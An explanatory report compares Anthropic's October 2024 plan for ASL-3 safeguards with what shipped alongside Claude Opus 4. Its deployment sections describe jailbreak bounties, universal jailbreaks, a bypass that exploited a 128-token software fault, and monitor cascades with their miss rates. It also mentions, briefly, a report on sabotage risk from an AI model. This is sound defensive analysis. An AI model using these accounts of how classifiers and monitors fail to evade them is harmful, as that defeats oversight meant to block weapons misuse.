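# Anthropic's "Planned ASL-3 Safeguards" of October 2024

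## What the October 2024 plan is and why it was non-binding

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, posted "Planned ASL-3 Safeguards" on its website on October 15, 2024. The text describes the defences the company expected to build around more dangerous future models, above all models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Half of it covers how to stop users from misusing such a model (deployment), and the rest covers how to stop thieves from copying it (security). Anthropic calls the descriptions "non-binding".

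The "non-binding" label matters because the plan accompanies a policy that Anthropic has bound itself to follow, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first published the RSP in September 2023, and version 2.0 took effect on the day the plan was posted. Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic (2023) had in mind an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy is voluntary, so "binding" means that Anthropic has publicly promised to follow it and has set up internal procedures to detect when it doesn't.

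### Safety levels and thresholds

The RSP uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems like a chess-playing bot. When the plan appeared in October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, whose security measures should stop most opportunistic attackers. None had yet needed ASL-3, the next level.

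A model moves up a level when it reaches a Capability Threshold, a degree of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic set two of these thresholds in version 2.0. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make CBRN weapons and use them. The test compares what a would-be attacker with funding and up to a year, but no special expertise, could do with the model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023. Crossing this threshold triggers ASL-3 safeguards for both deployment and security. A model crosses the other threshold, for AI research, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. For that threshold, Anthropic requires at least the ASL-3 security measures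 and expects to need stronger ones.

Anthropic must treat a model as above a threshold if it cannot show through testing that the model is safely below it, even if it has not established that the model has crossed it. The company applied similar caution in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 although it had not yet determined that the model needed it.

### What the two ASL-3 standards ask for

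For deployment, the test in version 2.0 is whether Anthropic's safeguards are robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability. There are seven criteria:

1. **Threat modeling.** Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which an adversary could misuse the system catastrophically.
2. **Defense in depth.** It must build several layers of defence, each meant to catch attempts that slipped past the one before.
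3. **Red-teaming.** Testers play the attacker. They must show that people with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.
4. **Rapid remediation.** Anthropic must find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) before they give an adversary meaningful help.
5. **Monitoring.** It must state in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted risk, and then review the system against it.
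6. **Trusted users.** It must set criteria for sharing a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls, such as vetting, give the same assurance.
7. **Third-party environments.** It must document how models meet all of the above on a partner's platform too.

The security standard protects model weights, a model's trained numerical parameters. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, namely hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programs that target many organisations with known techniques. It does not cover about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

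The security standard has four criteria. Anthropic must model the threats, align its controls with established security frameworks, plan audits whose findings go to management, and document how the standard will be met in third-party environments. Most of the detail is in the second criterion, which covers access controls, software and hardware integrity, monitoring, staffing, and existing guidance on protecting weights.

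The criteria in both lists mostly require a convincing argument or a good result, and very few specify a device or procedure whose absence an outsider could detect. Anthropic sets out the argument in a Safeguards Report, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds. If they decide to go ahead, they share the decision and the material behind it with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. If the argument fails, the company must restrict deployment and further scaling. It may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If none is sufficient, version 2.0 of the policy provides for withdrawing the model or, on the security side, deleting its weights.

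### One safeguard, three degrees of commitment

Access to model weights illustrates where the plan fits, because Anthropic wrote about it in October 2024 with three degrees of firmness.

The requirement is broad. Anthropic must be highly protected against theft of the model weights, which includes building strong perimeters and access controls around sensitive assets. If a criminal gang could readily obtain the weights, Anthropic would fail the standard and the restrictions would apply.

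Version 2.0 then uses softer wording, "We expect this will include", to introduce a list of measures that covers physical security, encryption, cloud security, infrastructure policy, access management, and limiting and monitoring access to the weights. This wording is weaker than a promise but stronger than a forecast. On a natural reading, Anthropic could omit one of these measures and still meet the standard, though it would need to explain the omission in its Safeguards Report. The same wording applies to the only specific number in the security standard, an estimate that roughly 5–10% of employees would need to work on security or something close to it.

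Only the plan describes what an engineer would have to do to get access to the model weights. Anthropic intended to end standing, high-privilege access by requiring more than one person's authorisation and a review of production code. Access would be temporary and carry the fewest permissions the task allowed. To get it, an employee would need to answer a prompt on a hardware authentication device, give a justification and obtain approval. Anthropic could have dropped the hardware prompt without breaking a promise, provided that the remaining controls still met the standard.

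The same is true of the rest of the plan. The deployment half outlines four layers of defence, mostly in the future tense ("will employ", "will be designed"), and some passages only suggest one way Anthropic might build a component. The security half lists seventeen controls, phrased as instructions. Anthropic says that many of them are already in place but doesn't identify which, and explains that it keeps the description general to avoid helping attackers. A reader in October 2024 therefore couldn't tell from the list how many of the controls were still only planned.

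### Anthropic had to publish a plan, but not this one

The plan's content was non-binding, but Anthropic was obliged to publish it. In section 7.2 of version 2.0, under the words "we commit to the following", Anthropic promises to release key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, including its plans for deployment and security safeguards but omitting sensitive details. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the web page where these plans will appear, which is also where the October 2024 plan is published, and anticipates updating them at least every 6 to 12 months.

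Anthropic had to give the public a plan but could change what was in it, which is unusual but coherent. The interval of 6 to 12 months is less binding than the duty to provide a plan, because Anthropic said it anticipated an update in that time but did not promise one.

Anthropic's stated purpose for the plan fits its non-binding status. In the preface, Anthropic hopes that sharing the plan will be useful to organisations working on similar systems and contribute to discussion of emerging best practices. The footnote in the policy has nearly the same aim. Both present the plan as something for other developers to learn from rather than a list against which outsiders could check Anthropic's conduct.

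### Why the details stayed outside the policy

The preface explains why Anthropic shared the plan, but the explanation for why it is non-binding is in the changelog for version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. There Anthropic reports that it made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that they specify the standard to reach instead of particular safeguards. It wanted to adapt the safeguards more flexibly as its understanding of the risks and possible defences improved. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the blog post that introduced version 2.0, argues more generally that the field moves so fast that it is hard to anticipate which measures will suit future systems.

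Anthropic also had a year of experience with a more detailed policy. In an account dated the same day as the plan, it lists several occasions when it had not fully followed the first version. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. All the lapses concerned evaluations, not safeguards. Still, having just reported a three-day delay as a shortfall, Anthropic may have hesitated to write seventeen security controls into the same policy.

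Keeping the list outside the RSP probably also makes it easier for Anthropic to revise, though this is an inference and the company does not give it as a reason. Changes to the RSP need the approval of the Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version before it takes effect and log the differences. Version 2.0 sets no such procedure for the plan, so presumably the teams that wrote it could revise it. The changelog describes a similar case, which gives the inference some support. Anthropic stopped specifying its capability evaluations in advance partly because the best tests change often, which made it impractical to have the Board approve them beforehand.

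The argument from flexibility is very convincing for parts of the plan. For example, Anthropic suggests that monitoring might use a cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, to scan exchanges and pass suspicious ones to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A policy that named those models would have needed amending with every new generation. The argument is less convincing for controls like an inventory of software or decoy files that expose intruders. These are ordinary computer security tools that don't go out of date when a new model comes out, and Anthropic had already put several of them into the policy once.

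### What the first version had contained

Version 1.0 of the RSP, from September 2023, mixed broad goals with detailed requirements. Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to meet several conditions, including keeping the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. World-class experts would have to attack the system and fail, which Anthropic expected to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Anthropic would also promptly patch any dangerous vulnerability it learned of, for instance within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. For security, staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, computers would run only allowed software, and each set of credentials would have a query limit.

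Anthropic had already hedged much of the plan. It introduced the security measures as "themes" and a preview, and usually wrote "should" when describing them. But it also wrote "we commit to", and only the Board could change the text that contained the measures.

Thirteen months later, many of the security measures reappeared in the October 2024 plan, often in more detail: the software inventory, the restriction to approved programs, multi-party control, sweeps of the premises for intruders, and decoys. Anthropic had moved them from a binding text to a non-binding one. So many remained unchanged in substance that they seem to have been less likely to become outdated than the argument from flexibility implies. However, Anthropic had run no ASL-3 model in the meantime, so it had little experience that might have changed its mind.

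The plan and version 2.0 both leave out other details. The 30-day minimum for retaining logs became "any necessary retention of logs", and the limit on queries is gone. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it does not try to set a number of red-teaming hours or a pass mark, because the right bar depends on other things, such as how fast it can respond to a jailbreak.

In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to publish a more comprehensive list of its "implemented ASL-3 security measures" once RAND, the American research organisation, released a forthcoming study on securing model weights. Anthropic had based the themes of its existing security list on that study. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post written when version 2.0 came out, a critic objects that RAND published the study in late May 2024 but the fuller list never appeared.

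The critic has a point. Anthropic did promise a list of the measures it had implemented, and Version 2.0 does not include one. The closest thing is the security half of the October 2024 plan, which is longer than the 2023 preview but mixes measures Anthropic had implemented with measures it only intended. One could reply that a full list of implemented ASL-3 measures was impossible before ASL-3 existed. On that view, Anthropic did not have to keep the promise until May 2025, when it presented its implementation of both standards in a separate report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

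### The page since October 2024

Anthropic did not change the plan's wording when it updated the page on May 26, 2026, or when it added an entry for August 14, 2026. The plan still describes teams as "currently developing" safeguards that went live in May 2025, and it still gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the example of a strong monitoring model.

Anthropic does not appear to have posted a revised plan on the page. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective May 14, 2025, still contained the commitment to publish plans and the footnote about updates every 6 to 12 months. In the sixteen months between the plan and the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic added three dated entries to the page. Two describe small revisions of the policy, and the third introduces a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. None updates the ASL-3 plan or sets out a similar one for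 ASL-4.

Whether this counts as a lapse depends on how much weight one gives the word "anticipate". The May 2025 report also contained more information about ASL-3 than a revised forecast could have. Even so, someone following the page Anthropic had named for the purpose would have seen one plan and no updates to it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the arrangement by introducing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for better safeguards that has its own web page. The Roadmap is public and not a hard commitment, like the October 2024 plan, but it comes with rules. Anthropic will openly grade its progress, keep past versions available, and try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. An appendix repeats the earlier reason for avoiding specifics, which is that a fixed list of controls for future capability levels has proved "overly rigid".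 Anthropic (2026) writes in its post explaining the rewrite that "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets borrow partly from the successes of earlier versions of the policy. The post does not name the October 2024 plan, though the plan was the clearest example of such a target for safeguards that the earlier versions had produced.

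## Deployment safeguards: the plan and what launched with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It announced the step on May 22, 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model calls the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". The company had ruled out a need for ASL-4 but could not clearly rule out a need for ASL-3.

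Most of the evidence came from comparing Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 did better on test tasks about acquiring a virus, concerned experts more when they red-teamed it, and was better at using tools and doing multi-step work. Several outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside it, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

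Soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, whether or not testing had shown a need for them. It wanted to be ready early and to start finding faults in its safeguards. It also kept the option of removing the protections if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The word "precautionary" makes the decision sound slightly more voluntary than it was, because the RSP requires ASL-3 for a model that Anthropic cannot clear. By launch day, the alternative was to hold the model back until testing was finished.

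Both the plan and the launch safeguards assume that a novice would need a model's help repeatedly to make a biological weapon, because Anthropic's biosecurity advisers said the process takes a long time and often fails. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the Safeguards Report for this launch, estimates dozens of queries over weeks or months. The safeguards are therefore meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a system's defences across most questions in a field. They are not meant to keep a user from learning a single, widely available fact.

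### Access controls

The first of the plan's four layers sorts customers before they send anything, using who they are and what they want the model for to determine which safeguards apply. Ordinary users get the standard set. For partners with special needs, such as safety testers, Anthropic planned a tiered system based on its judgment of how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its use would be. This vetting would make up for any safeguard that Anthropic relaxed.

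The exemption system that launched with Claude Opus 4 was close to the plan. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier actions, because some legitimate science overlaps with dangerous questions. An organisation must already have a relationship with Anthropic, which checks the organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on.

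Exemptions also give attackers a reason to steal access keys, because an exempt customer's key gets them past the main defence. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations. The published criteria for exemptions concern the customer more than the use. The plan would have weighed how beneficial the work was, whereas the Safeguards Report requires a legitimate business need.

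### Real-time classifiers

The second layer monitors each exchange in real time with two classifiers, which are models trained to sort content. One scores the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer while the main model is still generating it. Under the plan, the answer classifier would update its score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so users would not have to wait for a check of the complete answer. If either classifier detects harmful content, the system blocks the exchange.

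Anthropic built this layer from classifiers, using a method that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had described four months before the launch. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For Claude Opus 4 it had three categories: prohibited uses, uses that might be acceptable but come close to the threat, and clearly acceptable uses. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each category, and software translates and rephrases them to produce more. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

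At token $k$, the output classifier estimates $p_k$, the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, given the tokens so far. If $p_k$ passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. The system cannot take back a stop, so the score that matters is the highest one reached at any point. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on a blend of the current score and the running maximum:

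$$(1-\omega)\,p_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} p_j$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Training on the maximum alone is unstable at first because only the highest-scoring token provides a training signal.

An important difference at launch was that the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, while the plan had named all CBRN weapons. Anthropic states this in a footnote and adds that it was considering extending the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. For non-biological weapons, it relied on training the model to refuse and on other existing ASL-2 measures. Anthropic defends this focus by reading the deployment standard as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and concedes that its protection is weaker elsewhere. That reading is defensible, but a reader of the plan would have expected coverage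 of all four kinds of weapon.

Results in the system card indicate how narrow the filter was. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from a broad test of harmful requests, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Across the whole test, which also covered topics such as cyber attacks and hate speech, the share of harmless responses rose only from 98.43% to 98.76%.

### How the classifiers did in tests

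The first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A grading model compared each answer with those from a model without safeguards, and an answer with at least half as much relevant detail counted as a success.

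After an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), none of the 113 reports had succeeded on all ten questions. One had seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

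In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The system had held for five days. Anthropic estimates that the four spent an average of 50 hours each, with a minimum of 33.

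The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than real life would be. A grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon could learn this only by testing the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the system that withstood the earlier bounty refused nearly half of all requests, and participants broke the more usable version in less than a week. The results suggest that the classifiers made universal jailbreaks difficult, which is roughly what Anthropic claims.

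The classifiers that launched were smaller than the ones in these two tests and covered a different kind of weapon. Anthropic relied largely on automated checks to test them. The release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts built from 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. The company found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks through bounties and other red-teaming, and says it has remedies for all of them.

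Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak helped. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that ran a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are too small to show that the jailbreak gave no help. The gap between the two groups with a model is better evidence that this jailbreak made the model's answers worse, though Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

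### Asynchronous monitoring

The third layer checks exchanges after the user has received an answer, so it can use slower and more thorough models. Anthropic planned to organise it like a flowchart, with a smaller model selecting exchanges for a stronger one to review, as in the Haiku and Sonnet example. Confirmed jailbreaks would go to the response team and into the training data for the real-time classifiers.

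As an invented example, suppose that a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones. The cheap model costs $0.001 per exchange and flags 5% of traffic, and the strong model costs $0.01 per exchange. Scanning everything with the cheap model costs $1,000 and reviewing the 50,000 flagged exchanges with the strong one costs $500, for a total of $1,500. Reviewing everything with the strong model would cost $10,000.

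Suppose that each model catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it checks. The cheap model flags 90 of the 100, the strong model confirms 81 of those, and 19 get through. The strong model alone would miss 10. Using both costs 85% less but misses nearly twice as many harmful exchanges, because both models have to flag an exchange for it to be caught. If a flag from either model were enough, and their errors were independent, only about one of the 100 would get through, but the strong model would have to check every exchange.

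The obvious remedy is to lower the cheap model's threshold for flagging an exchange. If it flagged 10% of traffic, including 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the total cost would be $2,000 and about 11 of the 100 would get through, almost as few as with full review.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a layer of this kind, called "offline monitoring". It uses classifiers more powerful than the live ones to estimate how often harmful exchanges get past the live classifiers, to find jailbreaks, and to count harmless exchanges that were blocked by mistake. Privacy and data retention rules limit what it can track, and it cannot intervene during an exchange. Anthropic's short description doesn't give a sequence of models or a catch rate, so it's hard to judge how much this layer adds.

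### Jailbreak detection and rapid response

The last layer fixes jailbreaks after they are reported. In the plan, the reports come from the asynchronous classifiers or a bug bounty. Anthropic would then retrain the classifiers and test them against the new pattern. If it had no immediate patch, it could strengthen the model's instructions in the meantime, and human reviewers would handle unclear cases. It also planned to share what it learned with partners.

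By the launch, Anthropic had added to its sources of jailbreak reports. It describes working with firms that search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Before the launch, it had also run an invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards of up to $25,000, and it moved the bounty to Claude Opus 4 on May 22 (Anthropic, 2025). The Safeguards Report gives a reward range of $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculates that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a high-quality universal jailbreak takes 50 hours.

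The plan set no deadline for repairs. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the severity of the threat. According to the Safeguards Report, Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days, while new kinds of defence could take weeks to months.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Someone who needs months of guidance would lose access partway through if Anthropic blocked the jailbreak in ten days. The company expects a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. It admits that a novice might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. A few days of access could be enough for that attacker, and rapid response would then offer little protection.

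Anthropic's confidence in quick repairs rests partly on research from November 2024, a month after the plan. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how well a defence could adapt after seeing only a few examples of an attack. They took six known attack strategies and showed the defences a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, a step they call "jailbreak proliferation". They tried five ways of using this material:

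- generating text filters that match the attacks
- retraining a classifier that screens prompts
- training a simpler classifier on numerical representations of prompts
- showing the screening model similar past attacks
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Retraining the screening classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was about 1.3% with the full set of variations, compared with 12% without them.

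These are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models, so the study did not test Claude directly. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer notices jailbreaks after they succeed. They caution that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, which it divided by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Since retraining is quick, most of the delay in a real case would probably come from noticing the jailbreak and releasing the fix.

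### The classifiers in 2026

The plan had suggested monitoring with a lightweight model first and a stronger one second, and later research on real-time classifiers used the same arrangement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the older pair of classifiers was vulnerable because one of them judged answers without seeing the questions. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in context. It was harder to defeat but needed about 50% more computation, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. As in the invented example, they set the first stage to flag exchanges readily, since a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't block the user.

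Their final system has a first stage that needs even less compute, a "probe" that applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (weight 0.55) and the classifier's score (weight 0.45).

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions about CBRN weapons. A flaw is "high-risk" if an attacker can use it to get answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

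| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. The last system also had the lowest rate of flaws, and in about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. But that rate is based on only one flaw. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws, and if attempts were independent, there would be one or none by chance roughly one time in nine. Bounty results can also make a system look more robust than it is. Participants didn't find a jailbreak that got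 the small-then-large system to answer all eight questions either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% refusal rate for the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Their table shows that the older design was already down to 0.073% and that the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These figures are a better guide than the paper's contrast with the 0.38% from the early 2025 research.

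The bounty was still part of the defence in March 2026, when Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the deployed classifiers. Its questions still covered only biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This keeps working attacks from spreading, but it also means outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic to learn how often the classifiers fail.

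## Security controls: the plan and what was reported in May 2025

The security half of the October 2024 plan lists seventeen controls against theft of the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere, without the classifiers.

The plan mainly adds detail to a list of security measures that Anthropic had already put in version 2.0 of the RSP. The RSP's security standard names seventeen measures that Anthropic "expects" to use, grouped under perimeters and access controls, lifecycle security, and monitoring. Sixteen of the plan's seventeen headings match one of those measures, fourteen of them almost word for word. The two looser matches are researcher tooling, which corresponds to a "secure research development lifecycle", and red-teaming, which corresponds to "product security testing". Encryption is the only expected measure with no heading in the plan, and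 an Executive Risk Council is the only heading in the plan that fits none of the three categories.

### The seventeen controls

Five of the controls concern perimeters and access. Anthropic planned to give employees clearance levels and permissions based on their role, so that a stolen account or a dishonest employee could reach only a small part of the company's secrets. Under the same heading, it planned to teach staff about insider risk and run a programme to encourage reporting. Accessing the weights would require a second person's approval. Engineers would have to define new production infrastructure in code, which the security team could review, and Anthropic would audit its cloud systems for unsafe settings. For physical security, it would sweep its premises for listening devices and intruders, and have testers try to break in.

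Six more controls cover the lifecycle, meaning the software and hardware that go into building a model. Automated scans would produce an inventory of every software component. Anthropic would check outside packages for known flaws before anyone could download them and require a record of each package's origin. Employees' computers would come directly from vetted manufacturers and run only approved programs. Researchers would get tools that let them work without accessing the weights directly.

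The monitoring group has five controls. Anthropic would keep devices patched and restrict those that were out of date. Outside testers would simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. Anthropic would also collect its security logs in one place, monitor who accessed the weights, and plant decoys for intruders.

The Executive Risk Council would oversee all of this and periodically review whether the security programme met the company's legal and internal obligations. The programme was to follow ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, so it most closely matches the RSP's passages on existing guidance and audits.

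Anthropic said many of these controls were already in place, which makes it harder to compare the plan with the May 2025 report. If a control appears in both, Anthropic may have built it in between or may have had it before the plan. The ASL-2 standard already called for security keys in highly sensitive interactions, limits on where copies of the weights could be stored, and an insider-risk programme that tied access to job roles.

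### How four of the controls work

Multi-party approval protects the weights if a single account is compromised. If an attacker tricks an engineer with standing access into revealing a password, that password might be enough to copy the weights at any time. Under the plan, the attacker would also need the engineer's hardware authentication device and a justification that a colleague accepts, and the access would be temporary. The same steps obstruct a dishonest engineer acting alone, but they fail if two employees collude or if colleagues approve requests out of habit.

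The plan pairs this control with mandatory review of production code. The software that serves Claude to customers has to read the weights. Without that review, an engineer could change the software to copy the weights and would not need to request access to them.

Binary authorization is meant to stop malware on employees' computers, such as a program hidden in an email attachment, by blocking every program that is not on an approved list. (A binary is a program in the form a computer runs.) This can stop new malware that traditional antivirus software may miss because it blocks programs it recognises as bad. An attacker can still misuse an approved program or exploit a flaw in one. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that this control, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It added that such controls have proved particularly effective across the industry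 and called them a key part of its security strategy.

Provenance checks guard against tampering between the source code and the finished program. An attacker who controls the build system, which turns source code into an installable package, can add malicious instructions that nobody reviewing the source code would see. Provenance metadata records which source and which build process produced a package, and a cryptographic signature makes the record hard to forge. A computer can then refuse any package that did not come from an approved source and build process. The plan cites SLSA, a published framework for such checks. Provenance checks do not help if the malicious code was already in the source, for example in an outside library, so the plan also has Anthropic scan the packages it takes from others.

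Anthropic planned to install honeypots, systems that exist only to attract attackers, and to include fake model weights among them. These decoys are meant to detect an intruder who has already got in and is looking for the weights. An alarm on every access to the real weights would mostly catch people doing their jobs, because employees and production systems read them all the time. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake weights, so anyone who sets off an alarm there is probably an intruder. This is what Anthropic means by "high precision" detection. Decoys don't stop the theft, though, and an employee who knows where the real weights are can avoid the decoys.

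### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it organised its description of its security controls around six routes an attacker might take: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, expanding limited access, and removing data. The table pairs each planned control with its closest match in that description.

| Planned control (October 2024) | Anthropic's account in May 2025 |
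|---|---|
| Access management and compartmentalisation | Role-based access with minimal permissions; segmented networks |
| Access control for model weights | Two-party control: security key, justification, second person's approval, time limit |
| Infrastructure policy | Security review of infrastructure changes |
| Cloud security | Configuration standards; restricted storage locations |
| Physical security | Layered office security, monitoring and guest management; no mention of sweeps for listening devices |
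| Researcher tooling | No specific tools; minimal permissions in general |
| Software inventory | No mention |
| Software supply chain | Dependency scanning and package verification |
| Artifact integrity and provenance | Secure build pipeline with signature checks, using SLSA |
| Binary authorization | Binary allowlisting |
| Hardware procurement | Purchases from a restricted list of vetted vendors |
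| Endpoint patching | Device health monitoring; patching not named |
| Red-teaming and penetration testing | Red-team exercises, penetration tests and a bug bounty |
| Central log management | Central logging with automated analysis |
| Access monitoring | Monitoring of access to weights and other critical assets |
| Deception technology | Honeypots; no mention of fake weights |
| Executive Risk Council | No mention |
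| *Not in the plan* | Limits on outgoing data |
| *Not in the plan* | Cryptographically signed code changes |

Two-party control is the closest match between the plan and the May 2025 report, as both include a physical key and access that expires. Anthropic may already have had this control. The report lists it among the enhancements made for ASL-3 but elsewhere refers to its "continued use", and Anthropic had discussed the idea publicly in July 2023.

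The gaps in the right-hand column are weak evidence that controls were missing. Anthropic describes "selected" measures, summarises the familiar ones briefly to save space, and states that its summary omits some controls it implemented. It may well have built the software inventory and set up the council without mentioning either. Anthropic also reports holding an ISO 27001 certification, so presumably some group, possibly under a different name, was doing the kind of oversight planned for the council.

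A filled cell is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Nearly all of the information comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic calls important suggestions for improving it, but Anthropic does not say what they were. Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls evidently had gaps at launch. For example, an allowlist that exempts some laptops does not protect those laptops.

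Anthropic says it added more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. That count isn't directly comparable with the plan's seventeen headings, because most of the headings, like the one on access to the weights, cover several measures. Anthropic also says that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or security-adjacent roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. It describes this as "fulfilling this commitment", although "commitment" is a firmer word than the policy had used.

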